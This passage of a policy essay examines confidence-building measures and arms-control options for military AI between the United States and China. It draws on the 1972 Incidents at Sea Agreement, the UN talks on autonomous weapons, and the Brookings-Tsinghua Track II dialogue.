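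Stokes and Remler, writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, wanted to avoid "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation. They proposed that experts from the two governments work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and that the talks expand to conventional weapons. The US and Chinese militaries already meet at sea and in cyberspace, where AI may require new rules of engagement. Stokes and Remler thought US diplomats could speak clearly and with authority because Washington already had a policy on the military use of AI. They also saw the use of AI in American campaigns against Venezuela and Iran as a sign of US advantage over an untested PLA. If the PLA fears being overmatched, those campaigns would alarm it, giving it a reason to talk but also a reason to hide its weaknesses.

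Lonergan assesses what confidence-building measures can achieve by examining the AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. She does not count these as arms control because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no enforcement or verification. She would judge them by whether they make the two governments more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely.

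### How four of the measures would work

Under an incident-notification agreement, a military would promptly tell the other side when one of its AI systems had failed dangerously. The disclosure might be embarrassing and might expose a weakness, but it would make the other side less likely to mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act.

Confidence-building measures for military AI have Cold War models. A 1971 agreement provided for Washington and Moscow to communicate about nuclear-weapons accidents over their hotline, and a writer for Lawfare has proposed a US-China version for AI. Another US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities covered interference with command networks. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) explains that a side that detected harmful interference could tell the other, which had to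 stop it if its forces were responsible. A similar rule could cover an AI agent that strayed into a foreign military's network.

Notification fails if the system's owner does not yet know what happened or the other side does not believe the explanation. It may also come too late. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), members of an unofficial dialogue warn that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

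To give notice of an autonomous exercise, a military would tell the other side when and where it planned to practise with, say, 200 drones. If the PLA saw American drones gathering near Taiwan, it could check their position against the announcement and would be less likely to mistake a drill for the start of a war. But a military can use an announced exercise to hide preparations for an attack, and the other side can use the notice to decide where to send surveillance ships.

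The two militaries could exchange descriptions of how they test AI systems before using them, without sharing code or results. The aim would be to keep either side from wrongly concluding that the other is fielding AI in haste. If American officers believe that the PLA is fielding untested weapons, they may cut their own testing to keep up, and the PLA may then do the same. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety. The exchange fails if the descriptions do not match what units actually do. Chinese officers who had read Hegseth's memorandum, which lists testing among the possible "blockers", might doubt American assurances.

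Sharing testing methods with the PLA could also backfire, because better testing would make its weapons more reliable. Horowitz would prefer to share something like the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, which make a weapon safer without making it more powerful. He adds that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

Rules for encounters between uncrewed boats might say which boat gives way, how close it may come and how it signals a turn. Each side can check by radar whether the other's boats obey. The rules would prevent a navy from mistaking a clumsy pass for an attack run. But they would also reveal how each boat is supposed to react, which a hostile captain could exploit. For example, if Chinese boats always turned away at 500 metres, an American captain could drive them in any direction.

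Horowitz and Scharre looked for rules that each side would want to keep anyway. One such rule would allow autonomous craft to fire only if fired upon, which would give a navy that knew this a reason not to shoot first. But the advantages of breaking a rule may become too great. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare required attackers to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew. A submarine that surfaced to do so risked destruction, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

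### An autonomous vessel rams a warship

Suppose a Chinese autonomous patrol boat rams an American destroyer at night in the South China Sea. The boat may have had a faulty sensor, or it may have followed its program correctly in a situation its programmers never considered. Someone may have hacked it, or a Chinese commander may have ordered the collision, much as Soviet captains deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

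The American captain cannot wait for an investigation, because more boats may be coming. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes that American rules of engagement oblige commanders to defend their ships against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. If the captain sinks the other boats and the collision was caused by a malfunction, the United States will have fired first.

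Together, the four measures would have given the captain more information. A notice would have listed twelve Chinese boats exercising nearby until Friday. The encounter rules would have required the boat to turn away at 500 metres, so when it didn't, the crew would have known something was wrong before it hit them. The PLA could have called within minutes to report a fault.

The captain could not rely on that call, because a navy that had rammed the destroyer on purpose might tell the same story. But the crew could watch the other eleven boats. If all eleven stopped, the PLA would have given up the chance of a quick second attack, which would be better evidence than anything said on the phone. Later, the two navies could compare radar tracks. If they had already shared their testing practices, American officers could also ask why the boat's tests had missed the fault.

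These measures would help much less if the PLA had lost contact with its boats and could not stop them. If the ramming was deliberate, the announced exercise would even have given the PLA an excuse to have the boats there.

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If an American vessel rammed a Chinese frigate, for example, Washington would have to reassure Chinese officers who already feared an attack. American commanders might pull their other vessels back to calm the situation, but the Chinese officers might conclude that they were clearing the area for an air strike. To avoid this, the two navies would have to agree in advance on what a withdrawal means.

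### The record of the 1972 agreement

The best evidence that encounter rules can work comes from the Cold War. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another and their aircraft made threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. The Soviet navy had been growing since the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the agreement is a reasonable precedent for a PLA that is trying to catch up.

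The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarizes the agreement's main rules. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges, and surveillance ships must keep a safe distance. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and delegations meet every year to review them. The agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

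The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement survived a severe test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy had sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch a Soviet anti-submarine exercise, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how a Pentagon legal adviser persuaded his superiors not to. He argued that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the more lavish entertainment.

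According to John Lehman, the US navy secretary, these meetings changed both sides' behaviour. He said in 1983 that when Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. By 1985 Lehman thought incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Lehman was praising his own navy's work, and the end of the Vietnam War might also have reduced the number of encounters. Horowitz concludes that the agreement lowered the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018) notes that Winkler's history lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and Soviet, Russian or Chinese forces. But American and Russian officers were still meeting in Moscow in July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement*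 (2018), four years after Russia seized Crimea.

Autonomous craft would reopen an old argument about the wording of the 1972 agreement. The Soviets wanted it to set minimum distances, but the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct and prevailed. The agreement calls for aircraft commanders to use the "greatest caution and prudence". A pilot can interpret that phrase, but a programmer has to turn it into numbers. If each navy chose its own numbers, their craft could still surprise each other. A published minimum distance would solve that problem, but every captain would then know exactly how close he could go.

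### The record of the US-China hotlines

Washington and Beijing already have confidence-building agreements. A 1998 accord set up regular consultations on maritime safety, and a 2014 accord set rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Horowitz and Scharre concede that dangerous incidents continued.

The two countries also have a crisis line, the Defense Telephone Link, but the PLA would not connect the American defence secretary on it during the 2023 balloon incident. Kimmel notes that Beijing had also pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade and after a Chinese jet collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. China has thus tended to suspend contact in a crisis, when it is most useful, whereas the Soviet and American navies kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan.

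Still, calls between the two militaries have sometimes gone through. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States was going to attack. His counterpart had reason to doubt that an American would warn an enemy, but the call at least let Milley directly address the fear of an attack.

Analysts argue that a telephone line needs regular meetings to support it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that US-China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. They propose a standing body modelled on the maritime consultations, which would agree on definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first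 AI crisis*, likewise argue for a "habit of talking". Regular meetings would help officers understand a call, but they would not make anyone answer it if China's leaders had decided that silence was the better signal.

### Why Beijing or Washington might refuse

Beijing may believe that transparency benefits the stronger side. A weak military can deter an attack partly by hiding how weak it is. According to scholars cited by Kühn and Williams, China sees American offers of bilateral arms control as a way to undermine its deterrent. This is a serious problem for the parity reading, because a PLA that values predictability out of fear would see openness as dangerous for the same reason.

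Confidence-building can begin with measures that reveal conduct but keep capabilities hidden. China already exchanges notices of missile launches with Russia, so it does not reject notification in principle. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, called for confidence-building with the United States on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Kühn and Williams add that Beijing may value the prestige of acting as a responsible great power. However, Zhou's article is not PLA policy, and China trusts Russia more than it trusts the United States.

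Chinese officials also object that safety rules make risky behaviour easier. In a 2023 paper on nuclear risks, Beijing wrote that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management". Kühn and Williams interpret this as a complaint about American warships sailing near China. In Beijing's view, the destroyer in the ramming case should not have been there, and rules that made such voyages safer would encourage more of them. Autonomous craft strengthen the objection, because a navy may take more risks when no sailors are aboard.

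Defenders of encounter rules can answer that the US Navy already sails there without them. The 1972 agreement did not settle whether Soviet bombers should approach American exercises, but it helped make such encounters safer. This answer will not satisfy a government that mainly wants to keep the ships away.

Sceptics in Washington point to China's record on the 2015 cyber agreement, in which both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to help their companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Stokes and Remler admit that Beijing's poor record is "cause for vigilance". But hackers work in secret, and whether they broke the agreement depended on what they meant to do with the stolen data, whereas a breach of a minimum distance between ships is visible and doesn't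 depend on motive. The cyber precedent therefore counts more against an exchange of testing documents, which the PLA could falsify, than against rules for encounters at sea.

The last objection is that talks lead to accommodation. Kimmel, who favours talks, reports the hawks' argument that China gives up little in negotiations and may use them to delay changes it dislikes. Some experienced negotiators also have low expectations. Kimmel asked seven former US officials to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue, and they gave only two a better than even chance of real progress: nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Most respondents were Kimmel's own contacts, so the poll is only a rough guide.

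Stokes and Remler reply that diplomats can use talks to deliver firm warnings, which may strengthen deterrence. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, makes a more hard-headed argument in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks let Washington see how China is developing AI, where it is failing, and which vulnerabilities the United States might exploit. This argument may persuade American hawks to support a dialogue, but it would also confirm the PLA's reasons for revealing as little as possible.

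## If the PLA seeks an asymmetric offset: limits on specific applications

If the PLA wants AI mainly to offset particular American strengths, most of the danger to the United States comes from a few applications, such as jamming satellites or finding submarines. An agreement could limit only those applications, so negotiators would not have to settle how many drones each side may own. But these are also the applications the PLA would least want to give up.

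### The case that China has an offset strategy

Robert Work, the former US deputy defense secretary, and Greg Grant set out this view of China in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019). During the Cold War, the United States used technology to offset the Soviet army's numbers, first with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then, from the 1970s, with guided weapons and the networks of sensors and computers that aimed them. After those networks helped to rout Iraq in 1991, Chinese planners set out to offset American technology. They hurried after two humiliations. In 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups to the waters around Taiwan, which the PLA could not track, and in 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

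Work and Grant identify five lines of effort: acquiring technology through espionage and civilian companies, crippling American command networks, striking first with long-range missiles, holding secret weapons in reserve for a war, and leading the world in AI. Limits on applications would mainly affect attacks on command networks. They could do little about the secret weapons, because negotiators cannot restrict a capability that the PLA does not disclose.

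Work and Grant also divide the strategy into phases, in which the PLA moves from inferiority to rough parity and then to superiority. Superiority would let it push US forces back to the second island chain, the line of islands that includes Guam. They treat the offset as a stage on the way to dominance, so a limit agreed now might lose its value once the PLA no longer needed the offset. They concede that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way, and the sequence may partly reflect hindsight. Work had also promoted the Pentagon's own "Third Offset Strategy" while in office, which gave him a reason to see a rival Chinese one.

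*Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee 2023) describes a PLA that wants both symmetric tools, to fight a precision war as well as the US military does, and asymmetric ones, to get around American advantages. US intervention is the main obstacle to a successful Chinese attack on Taiwan, and either kind of tool might remove it. Lee adds that the PLA's doctrine of "active defense" may encourage it to use AI for an effective first strike.

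Work made a related point in *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), an interview with a US Air Force journal. He said that in a war of guided weapons, the side that hits the other's networks first gains a growing advantage, so both sides have strong incentives to strike first. Limits on such attacks could therefore give each side less reason to fire first in a crisis, as well as protect American equipment.

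The political scientist Fiona Cunningham suggests why Beijing might refuse such limits. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), she argues that China has used cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and conventional missiles as substitutes for nuclear threats. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it could not count on winning a conventional war against the United States, so it needed another way to put pressure on Washington. If she is right, giving up anti-satellite weapons might lead the PLA to rely more on nuclear threats, which would leave the United States worse off.

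### Which applications states could limit

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied earlier attempts to restrict weapons, from medieval crossbows to cluster bombs, and concluded that success depends on whether a restriction is desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on the weapon's military value weighed against the harm it does, which includes making crises less stable. Feasibility depends on whether states can draw a clear line, obey it and check that others do, and on how many states have to agree. Military value matters most. For example, the ban on blinding lasers has worked partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

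Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon for some purposes and forbid it for others. Early twentieth-century rules on the use of submarines and bombers collapsed in wartime. But they also think AI is too broad to ban outright. A pledge of "no AI" would resemble a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. The best application limit would therefore be a complete ban on one clearly described act.

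Scharre and Lamberth did not rank the applications below, but their criteria suggest this order, from most to least promising:

| Application | Which side would give up more | Could the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on command systems | Roughly equal for nuclear command; China if the limit covers all command networks | Rarely before the damage is done |
| Attacks on satellites | China, because US forces rely more on satellites | Usually for a close approach; less reliably for jamming |
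| Tracking of missile submarines | The United States now; China later, if its sensors improve | Hardly ever |
| Drone swarms | Both, since each has plans for them around Taiwan | Partly for the drones; not for their software |
| Deception of decision-support software | Unclear | Perhaps never |

A limit on cyberattacks ranks first only if it is confined to nuclear command. Few states would have to agree to it, the line it draws is fairly simple, and disabling an enemy's nuclear command is extremely dangerous and of little use in a limited war. A ban on cyberattacks against all command networks would rank near the bottom of the list, because crippling those networks is central to the offset.

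For satellites, the two countries could set a minimum distance between one side's spacecraft and the other's. Each could check compliance with radars and telescopes, regardless of what software steered the spacecraft. Formal talks on anti-satellite weapons failed during the Cold War, but Scharre and Lamberth count the superpowers' decision not to pursue such weapons as a rare case of restraint without an agreement. A distance rule would not cover jamming from the ground, where AI might help the PLA most.

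A ban on tracking missile submarines would protect the forces most likely to survive a nuclear first strike. It would be hard to obey because a sensor network used to detect attack submarines also detects missile submarines. Scientific equipment complicates the ban further. A paper from the Hoover Institution describes the *Haiyi*, an underwater glider that a Chinese research institute designed and that scientists have used in the South China Sea. The PLA could use this quiet glider to help find foreign submarines. An American crew that came across one could not tell what it was being used to detect.

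Drone swarms pose a different problem because an observer cannot tell an autonomous drone from a remotely controlled one. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest that states worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones. Cold War negotiators similarly banned or limited whole classes of missiles because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But a ban on small armed drones would be a broad cap rather than a limit on a specific application, and many other countries would have to join. It would also take away weapons that the PLA and the US military both value highly. An exhibit at China's Military Museum shows a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier alongside crewed aircraft, and the Pentagon wants cheap drones to stop an invasion fleet.

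Deception comes last because armies have always practised it, and nobody has drawn a clear line between a decoy tank that fools a pilot and a doctored image that fools the pilot's software. The victim may also mistake the software's error for an ordinary malfunction. The PLA might gain more from a ban on deceiving military software if it relied heavily on software because it distrusted its own officers, but its commanders could not tell whether the Americans were complying.

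### A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command

The United States and China could each promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use. They would first have to agree on what counts as using AI, what counts as interfering, and which systems belong to NC3.

AI could help an attacker find an unknown flaw in a command network, choose the best signal for jamming a warning radar, or imitate a commander's voice. If the network failed, officers could not tell whether a person or a program had found the flaw, and the danger would be the same either way. The pledge would be clearer if it banned interference by any means. But it would then also cover missile strikes on radars and command posts, so both militaries would give up more.

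"Interfere" could cover several kinds of act:

- intercepting signals from outside the network
- breaking in to copy information
- leaving dormant code that could later block an order
- altering warning data or stopping orders from getting through

If the pledge banned only the last of these, each side could spend years preparing for it and activate its code on the first day of a war. If it banned interception as well, neither side would sign, because each wants to know whether the other is preparing a nuclear attack. The most practical pledge would probably let the two countries go on listening from outside but ban any break-in, whatever its purpose. A victim who discovers an intruder cannot know whether it came to spy or to sabotage, and might assume the worst. Intelligence agencies on both sides would still object to losing a source.

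Agreeing on a list of protected systems would be even harder. The PLA Rocket Force has both nuclear and conventional missiles, and American early-warning satellites can detect the launch of either. If Beijing declared a network shared by both kinds of missile off-limits, the pledge would also protect the conventional missiles it might fire at American ships. The two governments could instead list only purely nuclear systems. But that would leave out the shared systems, where an attack on conventional forces is most likely to look like preparation for a nuclear strike. It would also reveal to each side what the other most needed to protect.

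The model of restraint shows how much the definition matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a narrow pledge is worth 3 to Washington if both sides keep it, 2 if only China does, 1 if neither does and 0 if only the United States does. Washington should then sign if it puts the chance that Beijing will reciprocate above 0.5. A broad pledge that covered shared networks would hurt the United States much more if China cheated, because American forces would have spared the networks that guide the PLA's conventional missiles. If keeping the broad pledge alone were worth −3 to Washington and the other values stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 0.8. An optimist who put the chance at 0.7 would sign the narrow pledge and refuse the broad one.

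If the dominance reading is right, the PLA would keep trying to get into American networks whatever it signed. But even if it expected to win a conventional war, it would have good reason to leave American nuclear command alone, because the United States might use its nuclear forces if it feared losing them. Washington could continue to harden its networks and watch for intruders. It would mainly give up the option of disabling China's nuclear forces at the start of a war, which some American planners would want to keep.

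The pledge looks most useful if the PLA is seeking parity. Lee reports that Chinese authors worry that American AI could automatically find weaknesses in China's command systems and leave its leaders less time to respond. An American pledge would directly address that fear, although Beijing could not verify that Washington was keeping it.

On the offset reading, the PLA would probably accept a narrow pledge but refuse a broad one, because it would want to stay free to attack the networks that direct American ships and aircraft. By Cunningham's argument, it might hesitate even over the narrow pledge if threats to strategic networks are part of its leverage. Americans who hold any of the three readings could support a narrow pledge, at least as a modest gain, and would disagree mostly about the broad one.

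### What Washington would have to offer in return

The weaker side is usually the least willing to give up its offset, so the PLA is unlikely to stop jamming American satellites in exchange for an American promise not to jam Chinese ones. Beijing also sees its programme as a response to the United States. According to Lee, the PLA's interest in intelligentization from the mid-2010s seems to have been a reaction to the American Third Offset, itself a reaction to Chinese weapons designed to keep US forces at a distance. Chinese negotiators would therefore expect the United States to give up something comparable.

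The obvious candidates for limits are missile defence and the hunt for China's nuclear forces. China fears that the United States could destroy most of China's missiles on the ground or at sea and shoot down the rest. In a trade, each side would give up something the other fears. For example, the PLA might stay away from American early-warning satellites while Washington capped the number of interceptors that protect the United States from long-range missiles.

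Some Western scholars have proposed parts of such a bargain. Kühn and Williams suggest that Washington consider acknowledging mutual vulnerability. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should stop trying to preserve the ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force, though they did not make this conditional on Chinese concessions about AI. Beijing has proposed its own version, a ban on AI-enabled attacks against strategic assets. The ban would protect both countries' missile launchers, but China has more reason to worry about its launchers, so Washington would concede more.

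A trade is easier to enforce if each side can see what the other has given up. Interceptors and their launch sites are large and fairly easy to count, and the distance between satellites can also be observed, so limits on interceptors and a minimum distance between satellites would work well as a trade. China could not verify a US promise not to use AI to search surveillance data for Chinese missile launchers, because the United States would go on photographing China for many other reasons and Chinese officials could not know what its analysts did with the pictures.

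American politics is a larger obstacle. In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield meant to stop attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones, nearly the opposite of the concession China would want. On the Chinese side, Lee notes that the PLA had reportedly refused even to discuss reducing the risks of military AI in official talks with the Pentagon.

Washington might have to offer less in a trade over time. As the PLA builds its own networks of satellites and sensors, it will have more to lose from attacks on them, and mutual limits will look more attractive. Washington could speed this up by adding spare satellites and backup links, because the PLA would more readily give up a weapon that it no longer expected to cripple US forces. Denial and arms control would then support each other. But if Work and Grant are right about the phases, the PLA would become more willing to limit satellite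 attacks just as it was gaining the strength to win without such attacks.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The longest-running talks on limiting a military use of AI concern lethal autonomous weapons. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. China has sounded more willing than the United States to ban such weapons, but it defines the ones it would ban very narrowly.

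In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Chinese diplomats divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- It operates without human control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

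States could negotiate a ban, modelled on the one on blinding lasers, on weapons that have all five characteristics in Beijing's definition. Each state would decide for itself how to regulate the rest. Lawfare described an earlier version of the definition, which Beijing published in April 2018, a few days before its delegation called for a ban.

Gerald Mako of Cambridge University explains in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the ban is remarkably narrow because it covers only weapons with all five characteristics, and that China had not changed this requirement by the end of the 2025 talks. The ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets if an operator could recall it, or if nobody could recall it but it attacked only warships. Few commanders would want a weapon that killed indiscriminately and could not be stopped, and the laws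 of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, such a ban might well succeed because states would give up so little.

The definition would barely restrict the PLA's offset. Jamming a satellite, tracking a submarine and deceiving a computer do not kill anyone directly, and the Chinese diplomats excluded autonomous drones that only gather intelligence. A swarm sent against an aircraft carrier would be lethal, but the PLA could keep the ability to call it off. The definition therefore fits the view that the PLA seeks an offset, but it is weak evidence for that view because a PLA that wanted parity or dominance would also want room to develop autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon does.

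Beijing says it will support a binding treaty once conditions are "ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution calling for progress towards one. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Beijing still prefers to hold the talks in Geneva, where it has a veto, and China's *Working paper* (2025) calls the convention's role "irreplaceable".

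The United States has stated its objections more openly. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a paper of 4 November 2026 in which US officials proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding document. They made three arguments, none of which depends on PLA intent: the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, states can update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

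The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide their next steps. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to open negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of such rules retreated on the last night. They had started with a legally binding protocol, but by about two in the morning they were offering to negotiate an "instrument" whose legal force was unsettled. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he has a stake in how readers see the result. He blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text and does not mention China.

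On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners saw it as two more years of delay. The United States also got less than it wanted, having asked for five years and a clearly non-binding document.

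The missing legal commitment may matter less than the fact that the Geneva text does not yet contain a rule. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status had little effect on whether states obeyed it, whereas a clear rule and the fear that an enemy would respond in kind mattered a great deal. Any of the 128 parties can block a rule in 2028, while a limit on attacks against nuclear command would need only the United States and China to begin.

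## What the unofficial US-China dialogues have proposed

Unofficial dialogues have produced some of the most detailed US-China proposals on military AI. Colin Kahl suggested the pledge against using AI on nuclear command networks as a member of one such dialogue, speaking only for himself.

### How unofficial talks work

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in Track II talks, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks are a safe place to explore new ideas because the governments have "total deniability." He says the talks he attends rest on mutual interest rather than trust. An American who thinks the PLA wants dominance may still want to know how Chinese experts would react to a runaway drone.

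Organizers have found ways to discuss accidents without arguing about blame. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games for one of the dialogues, wrote scenarios that did not reveal which country's system had failed. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams, as she explained in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

Before early rounds of the same dialogue, each side also circulated memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, one of the dialogue's founders, thinks these memos weakened the case for a "race to the bottom" on safety, because each side could see that the other understood the dangers.

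The results reach governments informally. Before a May 2024 meeting in Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials and arranged to brief them afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One participant said former officials can also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. He hoped the Chinese did the same but didn't know whether they did.

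### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing agreed to start a dialogue after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. They held the first round that October. Meserole recalls that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two governments hardly communicated. The founders began with only two countries because they believed useful nuclear norms had started between the superpowers and spread from there.

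The Berggruen and Minderoo foundations paid for the talks. The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that the teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists what the two teams had agreed by early 2024: AI-enabled weapons should follow the laws of war, they should operate under "appropriate" human oversight or control, and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The first two points require little of either military, since each military can decide for itself what is appropriate.

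The teams also found that they were using the same words for different things. They were encouraged by the five established nuclear powers, which had taken ten years to produce a joint glossary of nuclear terms. But each AI team wrote its own glossary rather than trying to agree on shared definitions. Brookings (2024) published the American one on 30 August 2024, and the team added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026.

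The term "autonomous weapon" shows why this was useful. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. By contrast, the narrow ban that Beijing proposed at the UN in 2022 would not cover any weapon that an operator can recall, even if it picks its own targets. Brookings (2020) noted that Chinese technical writers more often discuss "intelligentized weapons", a term that emphasizes how cleverly a weapon chooses targets.

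If China called for a ban and then built recallable drones, an American who knew only the Pentagon's definition might accuse it of breaking its word. Comparing definitions would prevent that mistake, but it would not show whether Beijing had chosen a narrow definition to protect the PLA's weapons.

### A joint paper on military AI crises

The dialogue's fullest proposals are in the 2025 collection to which Kahl contributed. It opens with an essay by Sisson, a Brookings scholar, who divides a military AI crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. For example, American software built to disrupt a Chinese naval network might contain an error (initiation). The software could then spread to a city's power grid and shut it down (action), killing hospital patients (effect). Beijing would have to decide whether to restore the power, retaliate or do both (response). If it retaliated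 with its own AI systems, another failure could make the crisis worse.

A crisis can start with a technical failure or with a government's use of AI. Sisson lists three types of technical failure: an error that engineers can identify, one that they cannot, and a signal distorted by nature. She sorts government uses by whether they disrupt a system or destroy it, and by whether the government intended this. Negotiators cannot tackle every cause at once, so she offers three ways to rank them:

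| Method | What the two sides would estimate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness | Nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probability |
| Volume | The number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system causes a crisis | Some scenarios are unforeseeable |
| Maturity | How soon a system will be ready for military use | Forecasts need constant revision |

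The choice of method would change the agenda. Negotiators who put the most serious risks first would probably begin with AI in nuclear command, while those who put the most mature technologies first might begin with drones, which both militaries already fly. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, would start with mature systems but keep watching newer ones, because an "immature" technology may enter service suddenly.

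Participants can apply any of these methods to accidents without agreeing on what the PLA wants. An American who thinks the PLA seeks dominance and a Chinese scholar who calls it defensive can both list the ways a drone swarm might lose contact with its operators. Neither military gains from its own malfunctions, so a promise to prevent them requires less trust than a promise to give up a useful weapon.

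The ranking works less well for deliberate uses of AI. An American who holds the offset reading would expect the PLA to attack satellites early in a war and rank that danger high, while a Chinese colleague might call it far-fetched. Intent also matters in the response phase, when Beijing has to judge whether the blackout was an accident. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, warns in the 2026 report that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts.

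### What Kahl and Sun would do

Kahl doubts that the two countries could verify limits on deployed military AI, so he looks for "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth having even if relations did not improve. He suggests exploring eight:

- a shared classification of AI failures and incidents
- agreed definitions of dangerous military actions involving AI
- an exchange of testing principles and procedures, without code
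- notice of peacetime exercises with AI systems, and a report afterwards on safety lessons
- standard procedures for communicating when an AI system has unintended effects
- a promise not to fake or manipulate official communications with AI, and agreed ways to verify a voice or text
- a promise that a person will authorize any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters
- the pledge not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command

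Several of these proposals would only make information easier to share or interpret. The promise about faked communications would also protect the other measures, because a call about an incident is useless if the officer who receives it suspects a deepfake. PLA units have sought deepfake software, so Americans have particular reason to want this promise, but also reason to doubt that China would keep it.

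The promise about peacetime encounters would restrict the use of weapons when, for example, a Chinese fighter intercepts an American patrol aircraft, but not in a war. Neither military would lose a wartime advantage, so even a PLA that sought dominance could accept it. The word "any" creates a difficulty, because some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a captain near a rival fleet would want to keep that protection.

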